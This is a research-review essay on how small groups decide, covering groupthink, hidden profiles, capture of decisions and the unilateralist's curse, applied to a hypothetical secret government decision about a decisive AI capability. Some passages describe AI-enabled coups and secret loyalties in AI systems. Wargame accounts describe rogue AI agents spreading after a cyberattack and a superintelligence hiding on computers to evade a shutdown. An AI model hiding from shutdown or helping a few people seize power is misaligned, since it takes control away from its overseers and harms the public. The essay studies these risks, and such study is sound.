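In 2005 the psychologist Robert Baron argued that the symptoms of groupthink are far more common than Janis supposed. People also censor themselves, press dissenters and look down on outsiders in groups that are neither close-knit nor in a crisis. Baron thought these symptoms would appear if members identified with the group, saw which view was dominant, and doubted their own judgment.

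In *How to defeat groupthink*, Sunstein and Hastie (2015) describe discussions they held in two Colorado towns about global warming, same-sex civil unions and affirmative action. People in liberal Boulder became more liberal after talking to each other, and people in conservative Colorado Springs became more conservative. In *Group Dynamics in Top Management Teams*, Peterson, Owens and colleagues (1998) applied Janis's model to the top managers of seven Fortune 500 companies and found some signs of groupthink even in successful teams.

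If the symptoms are that common, finding them after a disaster proves little. Suppose half of all groups fail, and self-censorship occurs in 80 percent of those that fail and 70 percent of those that succeed. A group that shows self-censorship then has a 53 percent chance of failure, up from 50 percent. Baron's argument weakens Janis's explanation of famous fiascoes, but it also means a committee of near strangers from eight organizations isn't safe from premature agreement.

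Groups can also agree too soon when nobody feels pressure. Suppose three officials are deciding whether to act or wait. All of them know the same three facts for acting, and each also knows two facts for waiting that the others have not heard. Each official prefers to act because they know three facts for acting and only two for waiting, although together the officials know six facts for waiting.

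In what psychologists call a *hidden profile*, a group has the information to identify the best option, but the information is divided so that no member can see all of that option's advantages. Garold Stasser and William Titus created one in a 1985 experiment in which groups of four students chose among three candidates for student president. When every member had all the information, 83 percent of the groups chose the best candidate. When the researchers divided the information, fewer than a quarter did. The students were free to share what they knew, but they mostly discussed what everyone already knew.

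Part of the reason is arithmetic, as with the Navy's Polaris teams. The more people know a fact, the more likely it is that someone will mention it. If each person who knows a fact has a 30 percent chance of mentioning it, a group of eight has a 94 percent chance of hearing a fact that all eight know, but only a 30 percent chance of hearing one that only one member knows.

A secret decision about AI could easily create a hidden profile. The company's testers might know that the model sometimes fails, while the intelligence agency knows that the rival has a second data center and the diplomats know that the rival's leader has threatened retaliation. Security rules might forbid them to tell each other. Schub found that officials from different departments already talk about different things.

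### Do groups correct hawkish biases?

In three large experiments, Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022, *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*) found that groups were as prone as individuals to biases that make people readier for conflict. These biases lead people to take bigger risks to avoid a loss, assume that harm was intentional, and think less of a proposal because an opponent made it. Neither giving a group a leader nor making its members equal significantly reduced the biases. Diverse groups were about as biased as groups of similar people and slightly more likely to end in disagreement.

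The bias about losses could matter most in a race. Suppose waiting means a certain loss of 60 points as the rival catches up, while acting has an even chance of losing nothing or losing 140. Acting loses more on average, 70 points, but people trying to avoid a loss often take the gamble. Kertzer told the Harvard Gazette, in *Would Russia have invaded if it wasn't just one man making call?* (2022), that this tendency may increase when people decide together. The participants were in online experiments, not deciding about war, so professionals might do better. But the findings give no reason to assume that a president's mistaken fear of losing a lead will disappear because he discusses it with seven people.

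### Remedies and the time they take

Janis recommended that leaders hide their preference at first and ask everyone to criticize. He also wanted separate groups to work on the same question, outside experts to challenge the members, and a "second-chance" meeting before the decision became final. Hiding the leader's preference at first has the best evidence behind it, from both the laboratory and the 19 crises, and takes almost no time.

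Naming each member's expertise in advance also takes little effort. Sunstein and Hastie describe a hidden-profile experiment in which each member knew a lot about one of three murder suspects. When the researchers told each group which member knew about which suspect, the groups' bias toward shared information fell dramatically. Before the first meeting, the government in the invented case could likewise tell all eight parties what each of them had studied.

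In 1972 the political scientist Alexander George proposed *multiple advocacy*, in which officials with different views argue before the president while a neutral manager makes sure each gets a fair hearing. George's conditions were that no side be much weaker than the others in information, staff or skill, that the president take part, and that there be enough time for a real debate. Jost's finding that leaders do better when they include their bureaucracies gives George some support. Multiple advocacy should help most when advisers know different things. It may do little when they share a bias, since none of the types of group that Kertzer and his colleagues tested removed a bias.

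Many organizations appoint a devil's advocate, but Sunstein and Hastie call the evidence for this practice mixed. The reason may be that the advocate is only playing a part. In experiments that Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues published in 2001, people who really disagreed prompted others to think of more and better solutions than devil's advocates did. In 2006 Stefan Schulz-Hardt and his colleagues reported that groups whose members disagreed at the start more often solved hidden profiles, problems in which members must pool what each of them knows to find the right answer. This was true even when nobody had initially favored that answer. A president would therefore do better to invite an official who opposes the act than to ask a supporter to pretend to oppose it.

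Sunstein and Hastie prefer a *red team*, a separate group that tries to defeat a plan or builds the strongest case against it. They point to its use by the armed forces, NASA and law firms, but wide use doesn't show that it works.

Accountability may help less with a decisive AI-enabled act than with other decisions. In a Dutch experiment, students played prison officials dealing with a riot. Those who expected to answer for their decision found it harder to agree and made less risky choices. But 't Hart and his colleagues argued that accountability works when a group fears failure, not when it is overconfident about a chance of great success. A chance to end a rival's AI program could make a group either fearful of failure or overconfident.

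Several remedies conflict with secrecy or a short lead. Officials can't consult trusted colleagues who aren't cleared to know about the capability. A second group doubles the number of people who know. Waiting a week for a second-chance meeting uses 4 percent of a 180-day lead but 35 percent of a 20-day one.

### A prediction of haste

This research suggests that a small group deciding whether to use a decisive AI capability will agree sooner, and after hearing fewer facts, if its leader announces a preference early than if the leader waits. This is an inference, because none of these researchers studied such a decision. The most direct evidence is an experiment in *Testing the groupthink model* (Richardson Ahlfinger and Esser, 2001), in which groups whose leaders promoted a solution showed more symptoms of groupthink, discussed fewer facts and decided faster than groups whose leaders did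 not. In an earlier experiment, groups that followed a set procedure took longer to decide.

Groupthink mainly shortens the time spent on assessing the situation, considering options and approving a decision. Suppose a careful government would spend 40 days on assessment, 20 on options, 10 on approval and 30 on execution, or 100 in all. A group that agreed at its first meeting might finish the first three stages in a week, but execution would still take 30 days, for a total of 37. Execution could take longer if the group had no plan for what might go wrong.

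Groupthink could also remove the protection that several vetoes provide. When eight reviewers judged independently in the earlier example, a bad plan had a 0.4 percent chance of passing. If they all follow the first speaker, who approves half of bad plans, the chance is 50 percent. Requiring unanimity might add to the pressure on doubters. In one experiment in Esser's review, groups made poorer decisions when they had to be unanimous than when a majority was enough.

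A small group can also be too quick to agree on inaction. Janis's candidates for groupthink include Chamberlain's appeasement and Admiral Kimmel's decision to concentrate on training before the attack on Pearl Harbor. If a president opens the meeting by dismissing the company's claim, the group could agree just as quickly to do nothing.

Secrecy, shared convictions and a limited time to act might favor groupthink in an AI decision. The evidence on secrecy is moderate. Secrecy insulates the group from outsiders, and McCauley found such insulation to be one of the best predictors of groupthink, but the only laboratory study of it in Esser's review gave mixed results. Hidden-profile research gives a stronger reason to worry about secrecy, because rules that stop members from sharing information can mislead a group even if it has no other fault.

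Studies conflict on whether shared convictions lead a group to agree too soon. McCauley found that groupthink was more likely when members were similar, but Schafer and Crichlow found no such link, and Kertzer and his colleagues found that diverse groups were no less biased. Adding people with different backgrounds may therefore do little unless they also bring different information or really disagree about using the capability.

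A closing window has the least historical support of the three, though it sounds the most dangerous. Both McCauley and Tetlock's group found that time pressure and other features of the situation did not predict groupthink. In *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making*, Schafer and Crichlow (2002) studied 31 cases from 1975 to 1993 and found that the situation had very little effect on how well groups handled information.

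The evidence on the other side comes from one disaster and from student groups. Esser and a colleague counted 88 statements bearing on groupthink in the official report on the space shuttle *Challenger*, which NASA launched in 1986 despite engineers' warnings about the cold. Twice as many statements supported groupthink as contradicted it, and the supporting share rose during the last 24 hours before the launch. But they had no comparable count for a successful launch. In a laboratory study, close-knit student groups made poor decisions when they expected a recording of their performance to be shown in training classes if they did badly, and better decisions when they had an excuse for failing.

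Investigators who suspect groupthink would have to show that the group ignored objections or information it had time to consider. A quick decision isn't enough evidence by itself, since officials whose lead really is running out have good reason to hurry.

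## When does a decision pass to a small circle, and does AI make that easier?

Groupthink concerns how a group reasons, while capture concerns who is in the group. If three people make a decision that eight would normally share, they have captured it, even if they argue carefully and change their minds. There is no capture if all eight attend and agree with the first speaker. Most of Janis's remedies for groupthink apply to the people already in the meeting, so they would do little for a treasury secretary who wasn't invited.

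### Do crises centralize authority?

Many researchers expect authority to become concentrated in a crisis. *Crisis Management* (Boin, 2008) reprints the classic statement of this claim and a critique of it. In the classic statement, from 1963, the political scientist Charles Hermann defined a crisis as an unexpected event that threatens something an organization values highly and leaves little time to respond. He proposed that authority then contracts, meaning that decisions move up the hierarchy, fewer people take part in them, or the same people have to make more of them. Of these changes, only a drop in the number of people taking part is clearly capture.

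Some of Hermann's evidence came from Dean Pruitt's study of the State Department. Problems that posed a greater danger to American aims required approval from more senior officials, but also more coordination. When time was short, officials consulted fewer people. Danger and time pressure may therefore have opposite effects on the size of the group, and a decision about a decisive AI-enabled act could involve both. Hermann offered his examples as illustrations and left the testing to later research.

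When a few people make a decision, others in the same government can act against it because they haven't heard about it. After the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in 1960, a small group met with President Eisenhower and agreed that only the State Department would comment. The White House press secretary did not hear this in time and announced that NASA would issue bulletins too.

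Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) argued more broadly that individuals, groups and organizations under threat process less information and concentrate control, which they called the *threat-rigidity thesis*. *Reexamining threat rigidity* (2009) adds that this response can do harm in a new or very large crisis, and that methods such as teamwork training for airline crews can reduce it.

Driskell and Salas call centralization under stress one of the most frequently cited propositions in research on organizations, but basic questions about it remain open. DeBode and Mazzei (2025), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, reviewed the work on threat rigidity and asked researchers to clarify which threats produce it and under what conditions. A president might see a decisive AI capability as an opportunity rather than a threat, and it is unclear whether the threat-rigidity thesis would then apply. It is also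 unclear who gains control. Xue (2022), in *The power dynamics of crisis decision-making teams*, compared the idea that power passes to a team's leader with the idea that it passes to the team's experts. In the invented case, the few people who understand the model might gain influence while the cabinet lost it.

In a 1993 article, the second that Boin reprinted, Paul 't Hart, Uriel Rosenthal and Alexander Kouzmin described seven things that can happen in a crisis instead of centralization. Leaders may hand authority down, informally or under a plan made in advance. Agencies may keep bargaining. Leaders may make no decision, freeze, or insist that the problem belongs to someone else. People on the spot may act before anyone can give them orders.

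After an explosion damaged the Apollo 13 spacecraft in 1970, flight managers on the ground gradually gave the astronauts a larger part in deciding how to get home. In December 1975, South Moluccan gunmen were holding a train in the Netherlands when other South Moluccans seized the Indonesian consulate in Amsterdam. The national crisis center was overloaded, so the mayor of Amsterdam played a prominent part in handling the second siege, although official plans called for a national response led by judicial authorities.

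A third case, which 't Hart and his colleagues count as decentralization, is less convincing. During the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, President Nixon was preoccupied with Watergate and left much of the crisis to Henry Kissinger, who suggested the nuclear alert that Nixon then adopted. Authority moved down from the president but did not spread to more people, so the case also fits capture.

't Hart and his colleagues chose their cases to show that alternatives to centralization exist, so the cases cannot show how common each alternative is. But they do refute the idea that crises always centralize authority. 't Hart and his colleagues suggest that much depends on how long people think they have. Agencies set their differences aside for a while if they must act within minutes or hours, but bargain more intensely if they have longer.

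On this view, a government with a 180-day lead would begin by bargaining. The pressure to shrink the group would come near the end of that lead, or when the intelligence agency reported that the rival was only two weeks behind. This is an inference from hypotheses that 't Hart and his colleagues did not test. Historians could test it by checking whether the attendance lists of past crisis meetings got shorter as deadlines approached.

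### The secret offer on the missiles in Turkey

ExComm got smaller on 27 October 1962, the most dangerous day of the missile crisis. Khrushchev had publicly demanded that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey, and the committee spent hours discussing whether to trade them for the Soviet missiles in Cuba. Many members opposed a trade because they expected the allies to think that the United States had given up their security to protect itself. That evening Kennedy met eight of the advisers in the Oval Office.

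Bundy described the meeting in his 1988 book *Danger and Survival*. Rusk proposed that Robert Kennedy tell the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that there could be no deal over the missiles in Turkey, but that the president was determined to remove them and would do so once the crisis was over. The others quickly supported the proposal, and the president approved it. The meeting lasted perhaps 20 minutes, and everyone there agreed to tell nobody else about the assurance.

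Besides Rusk and Bundy, the eight were Ball, McNamara, Gilpatric, Robert Kennedy, Thompson and Sorensen. President Kennedy had named twelve regular members of ExComm five days earlier, and Vice President Johnson, Treasury Secretary Dillon, CIA director McCone and General Taylor were missing. The group included Bundy and Thompson, who had argued against a trade that day, and left out McCone, who had spoken in favor of one, so Kennedy had not simply kept the people who agreed with him.

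An even smaller circle may have known about a fallback plan. In 1987 Rusk said Kennedy had also had him prepare a statement for the UN secretary-general to make, proposing a public trade, if the private assurance failed. By his account, only he, Kennedy and the intermediary, Andrew Cordier, knew about it. Rusk was recalling this 25 years later, and Kennedy never used the statement.

The decision on 27 October was capture in the sense used here, because a few people settled a question that the whole committee had been debating. It was legal, since ExComm only advised the president. It probably did some good, because it gave Khrushchev another reason to settle without causing a public quarrel among the allies. But the four who were left out included Lyndon Johnson, who became president thirteen months later. Bundy later admitted that the group's secrecy had misled colleagues, the public, the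 allies and later governments into believing that firmness alone had been enough.

That day, a decision in Washington moved from thirteen people to nine, but officers in Cuba, far from Moscow, made their own decision to shoot down a U-2, which could have started a war. 't Hart and his colleagues cite the shootdown as a case of local commanders improvising under time pressure.

### How secrecy keeps people out

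Kennedy did not invite the four absent members, and the others kept quiet, so he did not have to overrule or dismiss those four. People who don't know about a decision cannot object to it, ask for a review or slow it down. Secrecy can therefore remove the informal vetoes of officials whose main power is to delay.

In the invented case, the president could have good reason to limit knowledge of the model to six people, because each extra person makes a leak or theft more likely. If the treasury secretary later found out, she could not easily tell whether he had wanted to protect the secret or avoid her objections. If he had told supporters of the act but not opponents with the same clearance and as much reason to know, that would be a sign of capture.

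Secrecy also affects the judgment of the people who share the secret. In late 1968, shortly before Kissinger became Nixon's national security adviser, Daniel Ellsberg warned him about the special clearances he would soon receive. Ellsberg, a defense analyst who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, said Kissinger would find it hard to learn from anyone without them because he would keep wondering whether they would give the same advice if they knew what he knew. This would be so tiring that he would stop listening. He would also have to lie to these people about what he knew, and would come to think mainly about what he wanted them to believe. Ellsberg warned that he could become "something like a moron", unable to learn from most people in the world.

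Ellsberg based his warning on experience rather than a study, and he had seen the effect in himself as well as in his superiors. He described insiders who hear a fact but dismiss it because of who is speaking, whereas in a hidden profile nobody mentions the fact. If a treasury official warned the president's circle about a banking crisis, its members might think she would worry less if she knew what the model could do. They might be right, but they could not find out without telling her about the model's capabilities.

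Even a person who has a clearance and attends the meetings may have little influence on a decision, and an attendance list would not show this kind of exclusion. James Thomson, a former White House aide, described in 1968 how President Johnson's advisers treated George Ball, who doubted the war in Vietnam. They made him their in-house devil's advocate and regularly invited him to state his case. Ball felt that he had done his duty, the others felt that they had heard the opposing view, and the escalation continued. Thomson conceded that matters might have got worse faster if Ball had kept silent.

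### Can AI replace the people who might refuse?

Kennedy's secret offer needed only one messenger, but a decisive AI-enabled act would need people to run the model, plan the operation and carry it out. Any of them could refuse or tell someone. Critch relies partly on this point when he objects that a laboratory attempting a pivotal act would need staff willing to violate other states' borders.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this check. People who wanted to seize power have always needed help from many others, especially soldiers and officials. In August 1991, for example, the Soviet coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed after special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament. A leader would no longer have to persuade soldiers and officials if AI systems could do their work.

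Davidson and his colleagues describe three dangers. Leaders could deploy AI systems that are openly loyal to them, someone could build a secret loyalty into a system that others trust, or a few people could have exclusive access to the most capable systems. The third danger is closest to the invented case. Davidson and his colleagues write about illegal seizures of power within a country, whereas a small circle's control of a decision about a foreign rival may be lawful. In both situations, though, a leader who can act with fewer staff needs the consent of fewer people.

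To test the argument on the eight parties, the table separates, for each one, the work a very capable AI system might do from what only that party can provide. The entries are inferences, not findings.

| Party | Work that AI might do | What only the party can provide |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Planning and drafting | The company's offer of the model |
| Board | Briefings | Its consent |
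| Security staff | Running and guarding the model | The first transfer of access |
| Defense department | Planning and running a cyber operation | Command of forces that could deter retaliation |
| Intelligence agency | Analysis | Secret sources |
| Treasury | Forecasts and plans | Legal powers over money |
| Diplomats | Drafting messages | Relationships with allies |
| President | Staff work | The order |

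The security staff would lose the most. In the earlier example, training their replacements took 90 days, so a refusal on day 120 of a 180-day lead left too little time and stopped the act. If an AI system could take over in 5 days, the same refusal would delay the act by only 5 days, and the staff would no longer have an effective veto. But the AI system would first need the staff's permissions, and the staff themselves would probably be the ones to grant them. They would have the most influence when the company first proposed to automate their work, perhaps long before anyone was thinking about a decisive act.

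The defense department's cyber operators are in a similar position. The department's senior officers are harder to replace if the rival has nuclear weapons, because someone must still command the forces that deter retaliation.

AI cannot replace the chief executive, the board or the president in the same way, because their power comes from their authority, not their labor. A president who already had a copy of the model could ignore the board, and people inside the company could deceive the board, but neither would have its consent.

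The president can easily leave out the treasury and the diplomats, even though they are hard to replace, and AI might make doing so more tempting. He could ask the model to forecast economic retaliation and receive a competent paper within the hour, but it would not include what treasury officials had heard privately from foreign banks. The forecast would also come from the same system he was considering using.

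AI might not always help a small circle. Replacing staff with AI also removes the people who would notice if the model made a mistake or pursued some aim of its own, and a cautious leader might keep them for that reason. AI systems could also act as a check. Davidson and his colleagues want developers to train them to refuse to help with coups, and to give several institutions access to the strongest systems so that no single group has them alone. This training would help less with a lawful order that a president had given without consulting anyone, because the system might have no grounds to refuse.

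AI could even make it easier to consult more people. If it cut the treasury's review from 40 days to 4, a president could no longer say there was no time for one. This depends largely on who has access to the systems. If only the president's aides can use them, the aides will work faster but the treasury's review will still take 40 days.

No historical case can test the central claim, because no leader has had AI systems able to replace this many skilled people. Organizations that automate sensitive work could provide some early evidence. The claim would look weaker if staff objections there still delayed orders as long as they did before automation.

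### When any one party could act

If an act requires fewer people, more groups may be able to carry it out alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show why this is dangerous even when everyone means well. Suppose several people can each take an action, and each will take it only if they think it would benefit everyone. Some overestimate its value and others underestimate it. Because any one of them can act alone, the person with the highest estimate decides for all of them, a problem the paper calls the *unilateralist's curse*.

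Suppose the action is in fact harmful, and each of eight parties has a chance of 0.1 of mistaking it for a good one. As in Sah and Stiglitz's polyarchy, one approval is enough, so the chance that somebody acts is

1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.57.

Each party is right nine times out of ten, yet the harmful act is more likely than not to happen.

Bostrom and colleagues derive each person's chance of a mistake by treating their estimate of an action's value as the true value plus a random error that follows a bell curve. If the true value is one standard deviation of that error below zero, one person would mistake the action for a good one about 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one person does so is about half with four people and about 75 percent with eight. The problem is smaller for very harmful actions, since fewer people would get them wrong.

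One of their examples is the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who noticed in 1939 that splitting uranium might produce a chain reaction and an enormous explosion. At first he decided to tell nobody. After war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues. By their account, this triggered the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. A company employee who believed that a rival was about to catch up could make the same mistake.

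The figure of 0.57 depends on several assumptions, and the invented case does not meet all of them:

- Each party must be able to act alone. The treasury and the diplomats cannot run the model. If only the chief executive, the security staff and the defense department could, the chance would fall to 27 percent.
- The parties must judge independently. If all eight simply followed the same report, the chance would stay at 10 percent.
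- Everyone must be acting for the common good. A chief executive whose company would profit from the act might misjudge it more often than one time in ten.
- The act must have the same value whoever carries it out. A rival would probably respond differently to a president's order than to an unauthorized act by a company's staff.

AI could also raise the number of people able to act. If 20 engineers had access to a model they could each use without other staff, and each had a 1 percent chance of wrongly using it, the chance that at least one of them did would be about 18 percent.

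The curse also works in the other direction when everyone must agree, because a single mistaken refusal then blocks a good act, as with the eight reviewers described earlier. The argument is therefore a reason not to let the most extreme estimate decide, whether it favors action or inaction.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people who could each act alone share what they know, demand stronger evidence before acting, or defer to the group. In one version of their model, two people should each act only if their estimate of the act's value is more than 0.54 standard deviations above zero, and four people only if it is more than 1 above. A majority vote does even better in the example with eight parties, because the chance that five or more independently mistake the harmful act for a good one is about 0.04 percent.

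Secrecy makes these remedies harder to use, since people can't share information or vote if they don't know who else has the capability. A small circle that can't hold a vote could still imagine one and follow the likely result, but it would have to guess the views of people it had deliberately kept uninformed, and Ellsberg's warning suggests it would guess badly.

The strongest evidence against always deferring to the group is Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers. Most of the people with access to the papers would presumably have voted against leaking them, and Bostrom and colleagues admit that following such a vote might seem to have been a mistake. They also concede that history does not clearly show deferring would have made things better. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession against them. Bostrom and colleagues respond that successful lone actors may be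 easier to remember than failed ones, and that the curse may have done some good in the past by offsetting too much deference to authority.

The objection is weaker for a decisive AI-enabled act than for a leak. After Ellsberg gave the Pentagon Papers to the press, officials, judges and voters could still argue about what to do next. If a chief executive acted alone to end a rival's AI program, everyone else would have to deal with the consequences and could not easily reverse the act.

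## What have simulated crises shown about deciding with advanced AI?

Researchers have no real decision about a decisive AI-enabled act to study, so they have asked officials and experts to take part in simulated ones. In a *tabletop exercise*, people play leaders in an invented crisis and talk through their response, while a facilitator tells them what happens next. These exercises are closer to the subject than the Cuban missile crisis or European tax law because AI is part of the crisis, but the participants know that their choices have no real consequences.

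### An AI adviser in a crisis over Taiwan

*How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) describes an early exercise on AI advice in which a group of technology and regional experts considered a hypothetical Chinese blockade of Taiwan. The paper covers speed, misperception, groupthink and bureaucratic politics, but does not report how many experts took part or how long they took to decide.

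The organizers offered the experts an imaginary AI assistant that could suggest military actions and explain the likely consequences. The experts immediately asked how it worked and why it recommended what it did, and they wanted to compare its advice with that of the people in the room. This gave them another source of advice to assess before they could trust it. Chivvis and Kavanagh concluded that AI could slow a decision down, although Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, had argued in November 2023 that it could help commanders decide faster. An adversary's AI could also cause delay. The group considered a fake video of Chinese security forces arresting Taiwan's president. Such a video could lead Congress to demand a tougher response while officials were still checking whether it was genuine.

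Whether AI advice slows a decision depends largely on when people check its reliability. Suppose an AI system cuts an analysis from ten days to one, but the president's advisers then spend twelve days checking that the system is reliable. The decision takes three days longer than without AI. If they had checked the system a year earlier, the decision would take nine days less than without AI. Chivvis and Kavanagh recommend training with such systems before a crisis for much the same reason.

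Experts thought an AI adviser could either reduce groupthink or encourage it. It could suggest options nobody had thought of and criticize the plan the group favored. But one expert compared it to having Henry Kissinger at the table, and an analyst might hesitate to contradict a system that everyone believes knows best. A president could guard against this by having advisers write down their own views before they hear the AI's.

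AI might also strengthen the department that built it, which could well be the Defense Department because of its budget. In the invented case, the treasury might then have to argue against a forecast from the defense department's system.

Chivvis and Kavanagh also cite an experiment by Michael Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg, in which people were more willing to retaliate when an adversary's AI-enabled weapon accidentally killed Americans than when only a human operator was involved. If foreign leaders react the same way, an operation that did more damage than intended would be more dangerous if AI had run it.

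Nobody in the workshop used a working AI adviser, so its conclusions are expectations rather than observations. A stronger test would give the same crisis to twenty groups, ten of them with an AI adviser, and measure how long each group took to decide and whether the advised groups noticed errors planted in the advice.

### Officials in an AI emergency

RAND, an American research organization, has since run exercises on artificial general intelligence. Rich Girven, a member of the team, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year. They took more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 or 14 players for each two-hour run. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* gives a later total of "hundreds" of simulations. In the two scenarios described next, a facilitator plays the national security adviser, and the players recommend a course of action to the president over two turns.

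The first simulated crisis resembles the invented case. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarizes six runs in which players learned that China had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company said it had crossed a threshold it regarded as AGI, and asked for government support. The players had to judge whether to believe such claims.

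Players also disagreed about how much being first was worth. Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to slow its program or speed up the American one. Those who worried more about AI safety were willing to give up some of the lead for an understanding with Beijing. Players who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which the government could carry out only by bypassing its usual procedures.

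This is relevant to capture, because bypassing the usual procedures often means bypassing some of the people in them. It also fits the suggestion by 't Hart and his colleagues that how people decide depends on how much time they think they have. But the influence could run the other way, because someone who already wants an aggressive response may be more willing to believe that time is short. The players also only recommended a shortcut, and didn't have to exclude a real treasury secretary from a meeting.

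*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the second scenario. In it, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former officials and the rest were analysts. The response the players wanted depended on whom they suspected.

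| Suspected attacker | Response the players favored |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and preempt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| An AI agent out of control | Cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks |

The players thought these responses were mutually exclusive. Everyone in a session had heard the same briefing, so they could not settle the matter by pooling what each department knew. They looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that the attacker might have reached.

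A group in this position may be right to wait. Suppose the right response is worth 10 points, a wrong one costs 10, and each day of waiting costs 1. If *p* is the chance that the leading suspect is guilty, acting at once is worth

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10.

Waiting a week for a definite answer is worth 10 − 7 = 3, so acting at once is better only if *p* is above 0.65. In the game, the answer came a week later, in the second turn, when players learned that AI agents that nobody controlled had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world. A real government would not know when or whether an answer would come.

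In all four runs, the players then wanted to attack the AI agents but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also wanted to shut down vulnerable machines, but doubted that the government could do this selectively without help from the companies that made and ran them, some of which were abroad. By the earlier test, such a company would be a veto player if the government didn't have time to work around it.

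The players' lack of plans is weaker evidence than it appears for Model II's claim that organizations do badly at tasks for which they have no program. RAND designed the exercise to find out which plans and capabilities players wished they had, and note-takers listened for these, so a list of missing plans was almost certain. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) gives another such list, including better biological surveillance and early warning, from exercises on a different scenario.

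RAND also gave its players courses of action that, in the scenario, their staffs had prepared. The exercises therefore did not test Model II's prediction that planners who are asked for something new will often return with something old.

### Teams that race each other

In *Intelligence Rising*, a game developed by researchers in Oxford and Cambridge, players form rival teams, typically two governments and two technology companies. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling nearly 200 hours. Most games had 8 to 12 players, and at least 39 included people who worked on AI or were training to. Each turn, a team could take two policy actions, openly or in secret, and had to commit to them before learning what the other teams had done.

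Governments mostly reacted to problems that the companies' progress had already caused. Those that acted strongly on safety at the start sometimes shifted to other goals in later turns. Races between states often led to negotiations near the end of the game, but time was short and the two sides usually failed to agree on terms that satisfied both. When players did draft a hasty agreement, one side often broke it, and cyber or military conflict followed in the closing minutes.

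Under the veto-player model discussed earlier, parties might agree only when a lead had nearly run out. These games suggest that by then they may not have time to work out the terms. The negotiations were between rival states, though, so this may apply less to departments within one government, which a president can overrule.

Unlike RAND's two scenarios, these games sometimes gave players a decisive capability. Late in a game, the team with superior cyber power often won, usually because it could steal another team's AI research. Occasionally a team gained a decisive strategic advantage and the game ended before anyone had built the most advanced kind of AI. But a team usually had two or three members, so a few people could commit a government without asking a treasury or a diplomatic service. The games are therefore close to Allison's rational-actor model and leave out most of what could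 delay a real government.

The games do show one kind of split, in that American companies hid actions from their government much more often than Chinese companies did. The players may have been predicting how such companies would behave, or just acting out what they already believed about the two countries.

The facilitator's beliefs also affect the results. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. An hour in, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, though no Chinese official had made that judgment. Gruetzemacher and colleagues relied on the recollections of three facilitators who, they acknowledge, also helped design the game and write the paper. The facilitators had filled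 in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games.

Games based on *AI 2027*, a forecast in which superhuman AI arrives by the end of 2027, give players much less time to decide than a real government would have. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler describes a game with a dozen people, whose roles included a president, a chief of staff and a single representative of everyone working on AI safety. Adler played the AI, whose values were set by a roll of the dice. Each round lasted 30 minutes and stood for a few months, so if a round stands for three months, a 180-day lead lasts one hour of play.

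Even a quick decision can take too long to carry out. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes a game whose players included well-known AI thinkers and government figures. When the AI rebelled openly, the players had every server in the world unplugged, which took a few months of game time. By then a superintelligence was hiding on a few computers, and most of the players concluded that they had lost. This is one player's account of one game, and a different facilitator might have allowed a quicker shutdown.

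### Ministers, legislators and an AI opponent

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises, held in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, for cyberattacks, and the government had publicly backed and funded its developer. In the second turn, a competitor released a model with the same abilities, few safeguards and publicly available weights.

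The officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis or a routine problem, because nobody had agreed beforehand on what would count as a crisis. They also had no independent way to evaluate the model and relied on what its developer chose to tell them. Acting against the developer would have meant admitting that the government had failed to oversee it.

Under Model II, delays like these would occur in the assessment stage, and here they arose among senior government officials. They may apply only partly to the invented case. Officials can argue over whether a gradual rise in cyberattacks is a crisis, but a company's announcement of a breakthrough would force them to decide. They would still need some way to check the company's claim.

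On 21 July 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran a crisis game with a real AI system as the opponent. In the game, described in CSIS's *Red Kraken*, members of two House committees, from both parties, played the US government in a Taiwan crisis set in 2027. An AI agent trained on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played the Chinese government. Over three moves, each side divided its tokens among ten targets, and it won a target if it had three more tokens there than its opponent.

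The legislators spread their defenses widely. The agent first concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for about three to five days. Later it attacked logistics software that the Americans had left undefended, including the data for forecasting demand and scheduling cargo. The agent mainly gained time, because even a brief disruption could keep senior officials busy working out whether Beijing was sending a signal or starting a war. A rival that feared a decisive AI-enabled act could use the same method to prolong its opponent's deliberations while it got its own model ready.

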